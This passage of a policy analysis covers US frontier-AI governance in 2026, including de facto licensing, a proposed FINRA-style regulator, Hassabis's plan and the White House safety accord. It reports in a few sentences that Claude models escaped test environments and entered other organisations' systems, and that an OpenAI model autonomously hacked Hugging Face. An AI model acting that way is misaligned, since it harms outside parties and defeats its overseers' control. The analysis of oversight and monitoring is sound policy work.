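In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 had called for. In its announcement, the White House (2026) described a system that collects reports of flaws, ranks them by urgency, coordinates checks and sends information about repairs to the government and private companies. The system would use frontier models for this work and reduce duplicate scanning. It had already begun receiving reports.

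CNBC's July 17 report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), described a much larger role for the programme. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies and other organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen the members of Daybreak, a similar programme. Quartz (2026), summarising the report, cited one person as saying that Gold Eagle would become the central body for approving these partners.

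The official announcement does not give Gold Eagle the power to approve partners. Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the announcement also did not say which developers would provide models or which critical infrastructure operators would see the findings. A programme that uses restricted models to find flaws needs some way to decide who may run them, so Gold Eagle could have acquired a role in approving partners without the announcement mentioning it. But the only public evidence that it did comes from one anonymous source.

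There is better evidence that the government was approving partners by some other route. Records in Protect Democracy's lawsuit suggest that officials were already clearing partners more than two weeks before Gold Eagle's launch. The White House denied to CNBC that it was approving releases and said companies participated voluntarily. This denial does not directly contradict the records, because officials could approve the partners who receive a model early without formally approving its public release. The denial is harder to reconcile with the reported green light for GPT-5.6.

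### The de facto licensing argument

In August, Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, made the most detailed case that these events together amounted to de facto licensing, though no single one had created a licensing system. He argued that developers learned from the export controls what could happen if they displeased the government. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch at officials' request and waited for their agreement before going further. The framework that officials completed in August was secret, so the administration could set the standards, choose who received models early and influence release dates without a law from Congress.

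Conner (2026) returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article from October, when the framework was still unpublished. He asked which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. News reports had partly answered the first question, but a developer that had not seen the document could not base its plans on an anonymous account of it. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models before their release.

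Writers with different politics reached similar conclusions. On June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the administration's approach the worst kind of licensing because officials had acted after the release and without a clear standard.

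A licensing statute would normally settle several matters before a developer applied. The table compares them with what happened in June and July.

| What a licensing statute would normally settle | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models need a licence | Two models named in a letter | No published definition |
| What a developer must show | "Appropriate safeguards", with no published test | No published test |
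| How long officials have to decide | No deadline for lifting the controls | No published deadline |
| What happens if a developer releases without approval | Civil and criminal penalties | No penalty in law, but the example of Anthropic |
| How a developer can appeal | Narrow review in court | No formal decision to appeal |

The term "de facto licensing" better describes the case of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for officials to agree before launching the model broadly, although no public legal order prevented it from doing so earlier. The term does not quite fit Anthropic's case, because the company was legally required to get a licence, though under a law designed for exports.

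The summer showed that a developer could no longer safely assume that it alone would decide when to release a model with strong hacking abilities. It is less clear that the government had created an approval system, because two companies' experiences in one month do not show that every frontier model needed approval. The messages about partners suggest that officials remained involved until at least mid-September, but they concern early access, not public release. The framework also reportedly leaves out open models, which a general licensing law could cover.

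A statute might not give developers more freedom, because it could let an agency refuse a release permanently, which did not happen to either company in 2026. But the agency would have to apply a known standard and explain any refusal, and the developer could challenge it. Anthropic's June 12 statement supported government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner thinks Congress may need to let the President restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

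Licensing also raises a free speech problem, because courts are suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. These could include short deadlines and prompt access to a judge, similar to those courts have required when officials license films.

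### Heath's account of executive discretion

J. Benton Heath, a law professor, described part of this pattern before the export controls in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published by Just Security after the June 2 order. He saw the order as another example of the administration's preference for governing through broad official discretion, with as little rulemaking and court review as possible, and through alliances with powerful companies. He disputed the common view that Trump had turned from free markets to regulation.

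Heath borrowed the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They use the term for a point in an economic or information network that others must pass through, so that whoever controls it can shut them out. In Heath's view, early access to frontier models could become a chokepoint that officials and leading developers use to reward allies, punish opponents and set rules for everyone else. Because the order sets no limit on the partner stage, a model might in principle never reach the public.

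Heath thought the largest developers would cooperate with a voluntary system because government approval would make them look responsible and help them keep out competitors. A mandatory system might strengthen their position further. On this view, a law that made the same arrangement compulsory would not be a sufficient alternative to official discretion. Who writes the rules also matters, and the order named only AI developers as the agencies' partners in designing the framework.

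Events in June supported Heath's emphasis on control over access, and Lutnick's annex of approved organisations is close to what Heath described. The events fit his account of the companies' motives less well, since Anthropic lost its newest models for 18 days and OpenAI had to postpone a launch. Heath had also distinguished the voluntary order from export controls, which work through the threat of penalties. By the end of June, the government had used export controls on Anthropic and asked OpenAI to cooperate voluntarily. The companies had little power that month over the officials who were supposed to be their partners, though they may still benefit in the long run if they help write rules that smaller rivals cannot meet.

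Heath expected courts to quickly block any mandatory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. Lutnick avoided that problem by citing a statute. The one he chose also limits court review, so the executive branch gained more room to act than it would have had under the order alone.

### Complaints about case-by-case decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI both thought the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. Technology leaders also complained that officials were making up the process as they went along. Developers could not tell in advance which test results would lead to a private request, a delay or a legal order. Altman was uneasy about officials choosing who could use the best models. DW noted that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations for access to Mythos.

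Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed, according to PYMNTS. He said this left an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models. His criticism is partisan, but the testing centre's small budget and frequent leadership changes give it some support.

Sacks also became a critic. In May he had reportedly warned Trump that voluntary review could turn into licensing, and in June he defended the action against Anthropic. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, he called the model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Supporting an emergency order against one company is consistent with opposing routine approval for all of them. But the emergency order made routine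 approval more likely, because it gave other developers a strong reason to ask officials first.

Kimi K3 is weak evidence for Sacks's argument. Moonshot AI must have done much of the work on it before June 12, so American delays of less than three weeks can hardly explain its abilities. Routine delays could still matter, since customers who lose access to an American model without warning may choose a foreign one next time. In July the administration was considering an independent regulator, which could give developers more predictable rules.

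## The plan for an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA

### How FINRA regulates brokers

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026).

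FINRA's powers come from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. In 1938 Congress amended the Act so that associations of brokers could register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and police their own members. Membership was optional, but an association could forbid its members to offer outsiders the trade discounts they gave each other, which gave brokers a commercial reason to join. Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion article by Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy. FINRA now has more than 3,200 member firms, whose fees fund it.

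FINRA drafts its own rules, but they normally take effect only after the SEC has published them for comment and approved them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. Once in force, the rules bind brokers as law would.

FINRA's staff regularly examine firms' records and question their employees to check compliance. Rule 8210 requires members to hand over documents and testify when staff ask. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules. Expulsion is the most serious penalty because a brokerage that deals with the public generally has to be a member. A firm can contest a penalty before a FINRA hearing panel, then before FINRA's own appeals council, then at the SEC and finally in a federal court of appeals.

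FINRA's critics think it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has often made this complaint, and Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement. Bennett has said that the fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars occasionally than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, studied FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, which is low for an industry of this size, even though a new power may take time to use. The consultants found at least 13 firms that they thought deserved the label, though their count relied on public records.

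### The 2024 ruling on expulsion

The Constitution also limits what a private regulator can do. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot hand government power to a private body unless a government agency keeps control over how the body uses it. *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested whether the SEC had enough control over FINRA's expulsions.

In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine, a brokerage in Utah, had misused customers' money, and ordered it to stop. The next year FINRA's staff alleged that Alpine had broken the order thousands of times and sought its expulsion through a fast-track procedure, under which an expulsion took effect at once. Alpine could appeal to the SEC, but it would probably have gone out of business before the SEC ruled.

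In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine was likely to win its claim that this was unconstitutional. The court barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for requesting a review had passed. FINRA could continue its proceedings against Alpine and kept its other powers. FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge to the organisation, according to the Washington Examiner.

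The ruling matters for AI because the most important power of a similar body would be to keep a model off the market. A court might allow this without prior government review, since blocking one model is less drastic than closing a company. But a small developer with a single product could make much the same argument as Alpine. Someone also has to decide whether a developer can release its model during an appeal. Allowing release may expose the public to a dangerous model before the government has ruled, but forbidding it could mean that the developer wins its appeal after competitors have released something better.

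### Hassabis's proposal

Thomas had suggested a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and Google published a version in June. The idea attracted much more attention on July 14, when Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argued that competition between companies and countries was advancing AI faster than anyone could understand it. He called on the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

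The body would choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". Models below the threshold would be exempt, which would protect most startups and universities. The body could cover models above it, American or foreign, open or closed. That scope is much broader than that of the White House's August framework, which reportedly leaves out open models.

Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Kahn describes the period as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's text makes 30 days the maximum, as does Executive Order 14409. The reviewers would test for more dangers than the order covers. Besides cybersecurity, Hassabis listed biological threats and "other high-risk domains". For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, he suggested tests for deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. The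 assessments could also check that a model watermarks the images it generates and produces reasoning that people can read.

The body would update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. It would develop the early tests with the companies but eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that the companies could not train their models on the answers.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the United States, which would be a form of licensing. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety research organisation LawZero, said he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

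The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the risks became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based on an interview with him, gave this power as much prominence as the screening of models. The power to coordinate a slowdown would need careful legal drafting, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

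People who rarely agree supported the proposal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk thought it was a good starting point for discussion. Even David Sacks said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted outside testing of models before release and a body that could limit access to those it considered too dangerous.

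Some of this agreement may be due to what the essay left open. A company that dislikes regulation can support the voluntary stage and hope the mandatory one never comes. The largest developers could afford the tests more easily than smaller rivals, and a requirement that covered foreign and open models would apply to some of their cheapest competitors. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the plan a "self-serving roadmap". But Google would also have to submit its own models, and a company that only wanted to avoid oversight would have little reason to propose mandatory tests.

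### Bessent's version

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was already considering a similar plan. The story, which appeared in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Trump had not yet seen it. The White House said only that it was considering multiple proposals.

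*Exclusive / Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traces Bessent's interest in AI to warnings from financial institutions earlier in the year. They said advanced models could expose critical infrastructure to attack, including the Federal Reserve systems they use to send each other money. The plan was meant to satisfy both these institutions and the AI developers, who wanted more predictable treatment after the events of June. Both industries would have had a larger role in setting safety standards. Hassabis's board, by contrast, gave no special role to banks or other businesses that an attack would harm.

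The new regulator would report to the SEC in the version Bloomberg described, which Wiles was reviewing in mid-July. In other accounts, it would report to a Treasury official. The administration has not published the July proposal or the draft executive order that followed, so the Treasury arrangement cannot be tied to a particular version. The draft order may have changed the supervisor.

The choice would have had legal consequences. Congress has expressly authorised the SEC to hand powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. Kahn writes that it is the only federal agency with such authorisation, but the regulators of futures trading and the electricity grid also supervise such bodies. More importantly, the SEC's authority covers the securities industry, and putting an AI regulator under the SEC would not make AI developers part of that industry. OpenAI and Anthropic were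 both considering selling shares to the public, which would bring them under the SEC's disclosure rules, but those rules protect investors and do not set safety tests for products. A Treasury official would have had even less legal authority, because no statute gives the Treasury a comparable role over AI developers.

Thomas also considers the SEC a poor fit for practical reasons. It knows how to supervise a self-regulatory organisation, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge tests for cyberattack or biological weapons risks. He would build the supervisor from the model-evaluation part of the Commerce Department's testing centre and separate it from NIST, which is not a regulator.

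It was also unclear whether the plan involved a government agency. Bloomberg's sources called the new body an "independent regulatory agency" but compared it with FINRA, a private organisation. If it were an agency with power over developers, the President could probably dismiss its heads after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas argues that a private board would be beyond the President's removal power, and that its independence would matter more now that the supervising agency has lost its own. The April ruling in the Alpine case gives him some support, but it came from a single district court two months before *Slaughter*. A supervisor that can reject the board's rules and budget could also pressure board members without dismissing anyone.

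### If a developer refuses a test

Suppose a developer refuses to let testers examine a model it plans to release next month. A brokerage that turned away FINRA's examiners would break Rule 8210. FINRA could give the firm 21 days' notice of suspension, and the firm would face expulsion if it still refused to cooperate. It could appeal to the SEC and then to a court, but if those appeals failed, it would have to open its records or stop dealing with the public.

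A body created only by executive order could not make the same threat, because an order cannot require a private company to join the body or obey it. The body could ask for the model and, if the developer refused, announce the refusal. If the developer had signed a membership agreement, the body could enforce any penalties in that agreement, but the developer might be free to resign.

| | Broker refuses a FINRA examination | Developer refuses a test by a body created only by executive order |
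|---|---|---|
| Duty to belong | Set by Congress | None |
| Duty to cooperate | A rule with the force of law | Only what the developer has agreed to |
| Penalty | Fine, suspension or expulsion | Loss of membership or certification, and perhaps of federal contracts |
| Effect on the business | Cannot deal with the public | Can still release the model |
| Appeal | FINRA, then the SEC, then a federal court | Whatever the body or the contract provides |

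Thomas thinks a President could start setting up the organisation without Congress, though compulsory membership and binding rules would still need a statute. The Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protect the participants from antitrust liability. Developers could use such an agreement to form an early version of the organisation, write testing guidelines and submit them to the Commerce Department's centre for approval. Federal agencies could then choose to buy only from developers that followed the guidelines.

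Losing federal contracts would hurt a developer that sells a lot to the government, but a company with mostly private customers might accept the loss to launch ahead of a competitor. Export controls might be the stronger deterrent, and the Commerce Department could impose them whether or not the new body existed. If the department used them against a developer that refused a test, the body's tests would in practice be mandatory, but developers would not have the appeals that brokers have.

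The history of brokerage regulation shows that a voluntary body can attract members if joining is worth money. AI developers might join for early access to government expertise, or for a certificate that insurers and banks require, as brokers once joined for trade discounts. But membership for brokers became compulsory only 45 years after the 1938 law. Hassabis expected membership for AI developers to become compulsory quickly, and he wanted the body running by the end of 2026, according to Thomas.

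Some advocates of the model would give a private body fewer powers than FINRA has. The Cato Institute (2026) suggested that an AI self-regulator might investigate weak safeguards, require a developer to fix them or recommend that a model lose its certification as safe to deploy. Hoefer would have a federal agency make the final decision on whether a company may release a model. He would also make any mandatory system expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

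### Five design problems

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote the fullest critique of the July proposals, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They accepted that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable choice but identified five problems that its designers had to solve. Nguyen was formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Duffy works on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations.

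Their first concern was independence, because developers would be paying for the tests of their own models. They compared this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving it a minority of board seats. Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. But public governors can develop conflicts of interest, and the board's balance can shift even if the numbers stay the same.

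The problem would be worse for AI because the industry is small. No single brokerage pays for much of FINRA, but a body with five or six members could lose much of its income if one left. Thomas would raise the money through a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, is more sceptical. He thinks finance shows that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

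**National security** poses a problem that FINRA has never faced. A broker's records may be confidential, but a test of a frontier model could reveal a new way to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for foreign spies. Without the intelligence agencies' help, it might miss dangers that a foreign government would find first, but if they took too much control, it could become an extension of them without their legal safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues would have a small group of cleared intelligence officials advise on threats without writing the tests. The results would be divided into public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous abilities.

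The third problem the paper raises is **legitimacy** with people outside the industry and the security agencies. Allied governments may not want an American body funded by American companies to set standards for them. The public may not trust it if it ignores worries about jobs, privacy and inequality. The paper proposes reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protecting funding for tests of how models affect people's rights. A wider remit would make the body more representative, but could also slow reviews that have to fit into a few weeks.

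**Access and talent** determine what the testers can find. Developers currently decide, one release at a time, what evaluators may see, and confidentiality agreements limit what evaluators can do with it. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models used only internally, so that no company can quietly withdraw either. A developer that never signed would still be outside the system. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. If a high-quality AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, the Commerce Department centre's entire annual appropriation would pay for ten.

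The final problem is measurement. Models soon reach the top scores on existing benchmarks, results often come without a measure of uncertainty, and a model can change after its test. The paper therefore proposes certifying a developer's safety processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, and describing early results as provisional. This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's mandatory stage, in which each frontier model would have to pass an assessment. Provisional results make it hard to justify banning a model that fails or to reassure the public about one that passes.

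Their main remedy is to separate three jobs that Hassabis would largely give to one body:

- **Standards.** Neutral funders, with no money from AI companies, would pay for the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- **Infrastructure.** The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluation.** Public interest institutions would test the models. The authors suggest combining the security expertise of a research organisation such as RAND with the civil rights expertise of the Center for Democracy & Technology.

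A developer could then pay for the software that runs a test without influencing the pass mark or choosing the examiner. That addresses the conflict of interest more directly than adding public members to a board. It also overlaps with Gadinis's September argument for independent standards and auditors instead of a regulator under White House control.

The plan depends on neutral funding but does not identify a source large enough to sustain it. Nor does it explain who could stop a release if the evaluators found a serious danger. Dividing the work among several institutions might make a release harder to stop, because the group that wrote the standard, the group that ran the test and the government could each expect another to act. The proposal would make test results more trustworthy, but a developer could still ignore them unless Congress or an agency gave them legal effect.

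### The draft order stalls

By August officials were circulating a draft executive order for the regulator inside the administration. On August 18 a *Lawfare Daily* podcast (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) still described the regulator as reportedly under White House review. Then The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft had stalled. On August 28 *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the draft as a plan for a public-private organisation to supervise the release of AI models. At the same time the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite protests from Nvidia and other technology companies.

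It is not clear who opposed the draft order or why it was stopped. Sacks is an obvious candidate because he helped delay the June order, but he had spoken well of Hassabis's proposal in July. Rivalry between departments may also have played a part. Kahn reported that officials had been fighting over which agencies should lead on AI, and that the Commerce Department's centre was thought to have lost influence as a result. A new body under the SEC or the Treasury would have moved more of the work away from Commerce. The draft was also hard to reconcile with the administration's repeated promises not to create a licensing system, since supervising releases is close to what a licensing agency does.

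On September 25, Trump announced that Bessent would remain Treasury secretary and would not become the administration's AI czar, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026). Trump planned to appoint an AI adviser and create an "AI force", but did not explain how either would work.

Four days later, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson previewed a pact under which AI companies would police themselves. Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the pact raised questions about enforcement. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that by late October a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. Clayton had overseen FINRA as SEC chairman during Trump's first term. There has been no public sign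 since August that the draft order is moving again.

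## The White House accord of September 2026

### The developers' calls for a slowdown

While the draft order for a new regulator was stalled, the leaders of several AI companies began calling for slower development. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading companies to slow down. Sam Altman soon said that OpenAI would also welcome a slower pace, so that its models' abilities did not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring", according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026). Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"* (Pantazi, 2026) listed Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis among others who had called for a slowdown.

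Recent accidents made the warnings harder to dismiss. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In a Politico and Public First poll published that month, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity.

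The industry was divided. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down fears of runaway AI and stressed that each company was responsible for the safety of its own products. If the two executives are right, developers need neither a joint slowdown nor a regulator.

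### Trump's reply and the "AI Force"

On September 13, President Trump acknowledged that AI needed some rules but did not specify any, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also did not want to give up America's lead over China. The next day he called the warnings a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026). He said the only guardrail the technology needed was a "strong and smart" president.

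A President acting alone as a guardrail has limited means. When officials wanted Anthropic's models offline in June, they had to use export controls. A safeguard based on one person's judgement also gives developers no standard to plan around and may disappear at the next election.

On September 19 Trump announced an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, the military branch that Congress created in his first term. He also promised to appoint a new AI czar, a post the White House had not planned to fill after David Sacks left it in March. Pantazi noted that Trump did not explain what the force would do, how much money it would have or which part of the government it would belong to. ABC News pointed out that Trump would need Congress to create the force if he meant a new branch of the armed forces.

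In the same post, Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. He said the government would look for "BAD" behaviour using the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Sacks had made a similar argument three days earlier, when he told a conference that many existing laws and regulations applied to AI.

Existing law applies to AI companies, but mostly after something has gone wrong, and nobody is sure how much it covers. Duball describes two examples in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Anthropic warned potential investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it was unclear which laws covered harm done by chatbots. OpenAI was facing a class action over the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs relied on a California computer crime law and argued that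 OpenAI was liable even though its model had acted autonomously. A ruling for them might make other developers more careful, but it could take years.

### Vance's case for working with the companies

Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of the companies' motives. On September 14 he said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many developers "begging the government to regulate them", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He compared their requests to a Trojan horse, without naming any company or explaining what he thought it hoped to gain. He did not rule out regulation, and wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that dealt with the risks and kept the United States ahead of China.

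Two weeks later, on the day of the accord, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. In IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he dismissed the idea that AI would seize nuclear weapons, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films, but warned that frontier models already posed significant cybersecurity risks.

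Vance's suspicion has some basis, because large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would put a smaller rival out of business. But it is an awkward argument for partnership, because if developers can't be trusted to ask for regulation honestly, it is hard to see why the government should trust them to police themselves. The best reply is that a voluntary partnership doesn't let the largest companies use the law against competitors, though it doesn't bind those companies either.

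### What the six companies signed

On September 29, Trump had lunch at the White House with the leaders of the largest AI companies. Afterwards he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on his social media platform. It consists of a single page of text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and a page of signatures. Trump signed it, as did:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
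- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of xAI

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company was among the six signatories. Both had signed the 2023 commitments.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which begins with a belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is closer to the position of Huang and Zuckerberg than to Amodei's call for a joint slowdown. The accord describes four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models, but includes no request to slow down.

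**Internal controls** are the staff procedures and software used to monitor a model during training and after release. They should track its abilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as models had done in the recent incidents. Monitoring during training matters because a model can cause harm before its release. A check limited to finished products would have missed the accidents in test environments.

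**An internal team** should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. For example, if one group of engineers builds an alarm that sounds when a model tries to leave its test environment, this team would make sure that the alarm goes off and that somebody responds.

**An independent external auditor or evaluator** should assess the same controls. Assessing them is different from deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

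An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

This structure resembles how large companies check their accounts. The finance department keeps the books, internal auditors check its work, an outside firm audits the results, and a committee of directors supervises them all. But American securities law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited annually and to publish the auditor's opinion, and auditors follow detailed professional standards. Nothing in the four layers requires publication, and there is not yet an agreed standard for auditing a frontier model's controls.

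### What companies "should" do and what they "will" do

The most detailed criticism came from Connor Martin, former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he pointed out that the accord says the signatories "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, he wrote, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. He found the word "will" only near the end, where the companies promise they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" for safety.

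On this reading, the only firm promise in the accord is to hold meetings. A signatory that never hired an outside auditor would be acting against its stated belief but would not have broken a promise. Mascellino describes a slightly stronger text, which acknowledges that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense but has the signatories commit to them regardless. That wording makes it harder for a company to claim that it promised nothing, but it sets no deadline and doesn't specify how much a company must do.

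Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, in remarks quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026), "almost like a constitution in a way". The comparison is poor because people can go to court when an official violates a constitution, whereas the administration announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. Duball noted that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to act against a company that misled the public about its safety practices.

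Trump also argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models. This is partly true, but the Commerce Department's testing centre already evaluates them, and the accord itself relies on outside evaluators.

### Martin's test applied to each layer

When CFIUS finds that a foreign investment would threaten national security, it can negotiate an agreement with the companies to reduce the risk. Martin explains that the law requires such an agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He judged the accord as a whole by these standards and concluded that it leaves others to create the conditions for meeting them. The table shows that the four layers do not all fall short in the same way.

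| Layer | Would it reduce the risk? | Can outsiders verify it? | Can anyone monitor it over time? | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Yes, if they are good enough, but "robust" has no definition | No, unless the company lets them in | The company's own staff | No |
| Internal team | Yes, if it can delay a test or a release | They can confirm that it exists, but not how much authority it has | The board committee | No |
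| External auditor or evaluator | Yes, if it has enough access | Only if it may publish its findings | The auditor, if the company invites it back | Only through a contract with the company |
| Board committee | Yes, if the directors are willing to overrule managers | They can often see who sits on it, but not what it reads | Those who receive its reports | Partly, through directors' existing legal duties |

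The internal controls matter most because the other layers only check them, but they are also the hardest to judge from outside. For example, two companies could both claim to monitor a model for cyber abilities when one has specialists test it daily and the other runs a single benchmark before release.

An internal team is useful only if managers have to listen to it. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. According to company emails cited in Duball's article, executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI evidently had employees who could see the problem, but they lacked the power to make the company act on it.

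*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out four choices a company has to make about such a team: what it examines (individual models, the systems built around them or the company's decision-making), whether to use the company's own staff or outsiders, how often to carry out audits and how much sensitive information the auditors may see. The accord settles the second choice by requiring an internal team, and partly settles the first by requiring that team to check all the controls. Each company decides the other two itself, so one could satisfy the text with an annual review by people who never see an unreleased model.

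The external auditor is the best protection against a company that misleads itself or the public. But the company would choose the auditor, probably pay it, and decide what it could see. Critics had already found this conflict of interest in the FINRA plan, but the accord, unlike that plan, has no supervising agency such as the SEC.

The board committee comes closest to having real power, since directors can dismiss a chief executive or postpone a release. Directors also have legal duties apart from the accord, and shareholders can sometimes sue those who ignored serious warnings. But directors owe these duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, not to a hospital that a model attacks. They may also have little real independence when one person controls the company. Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can choose its directors.

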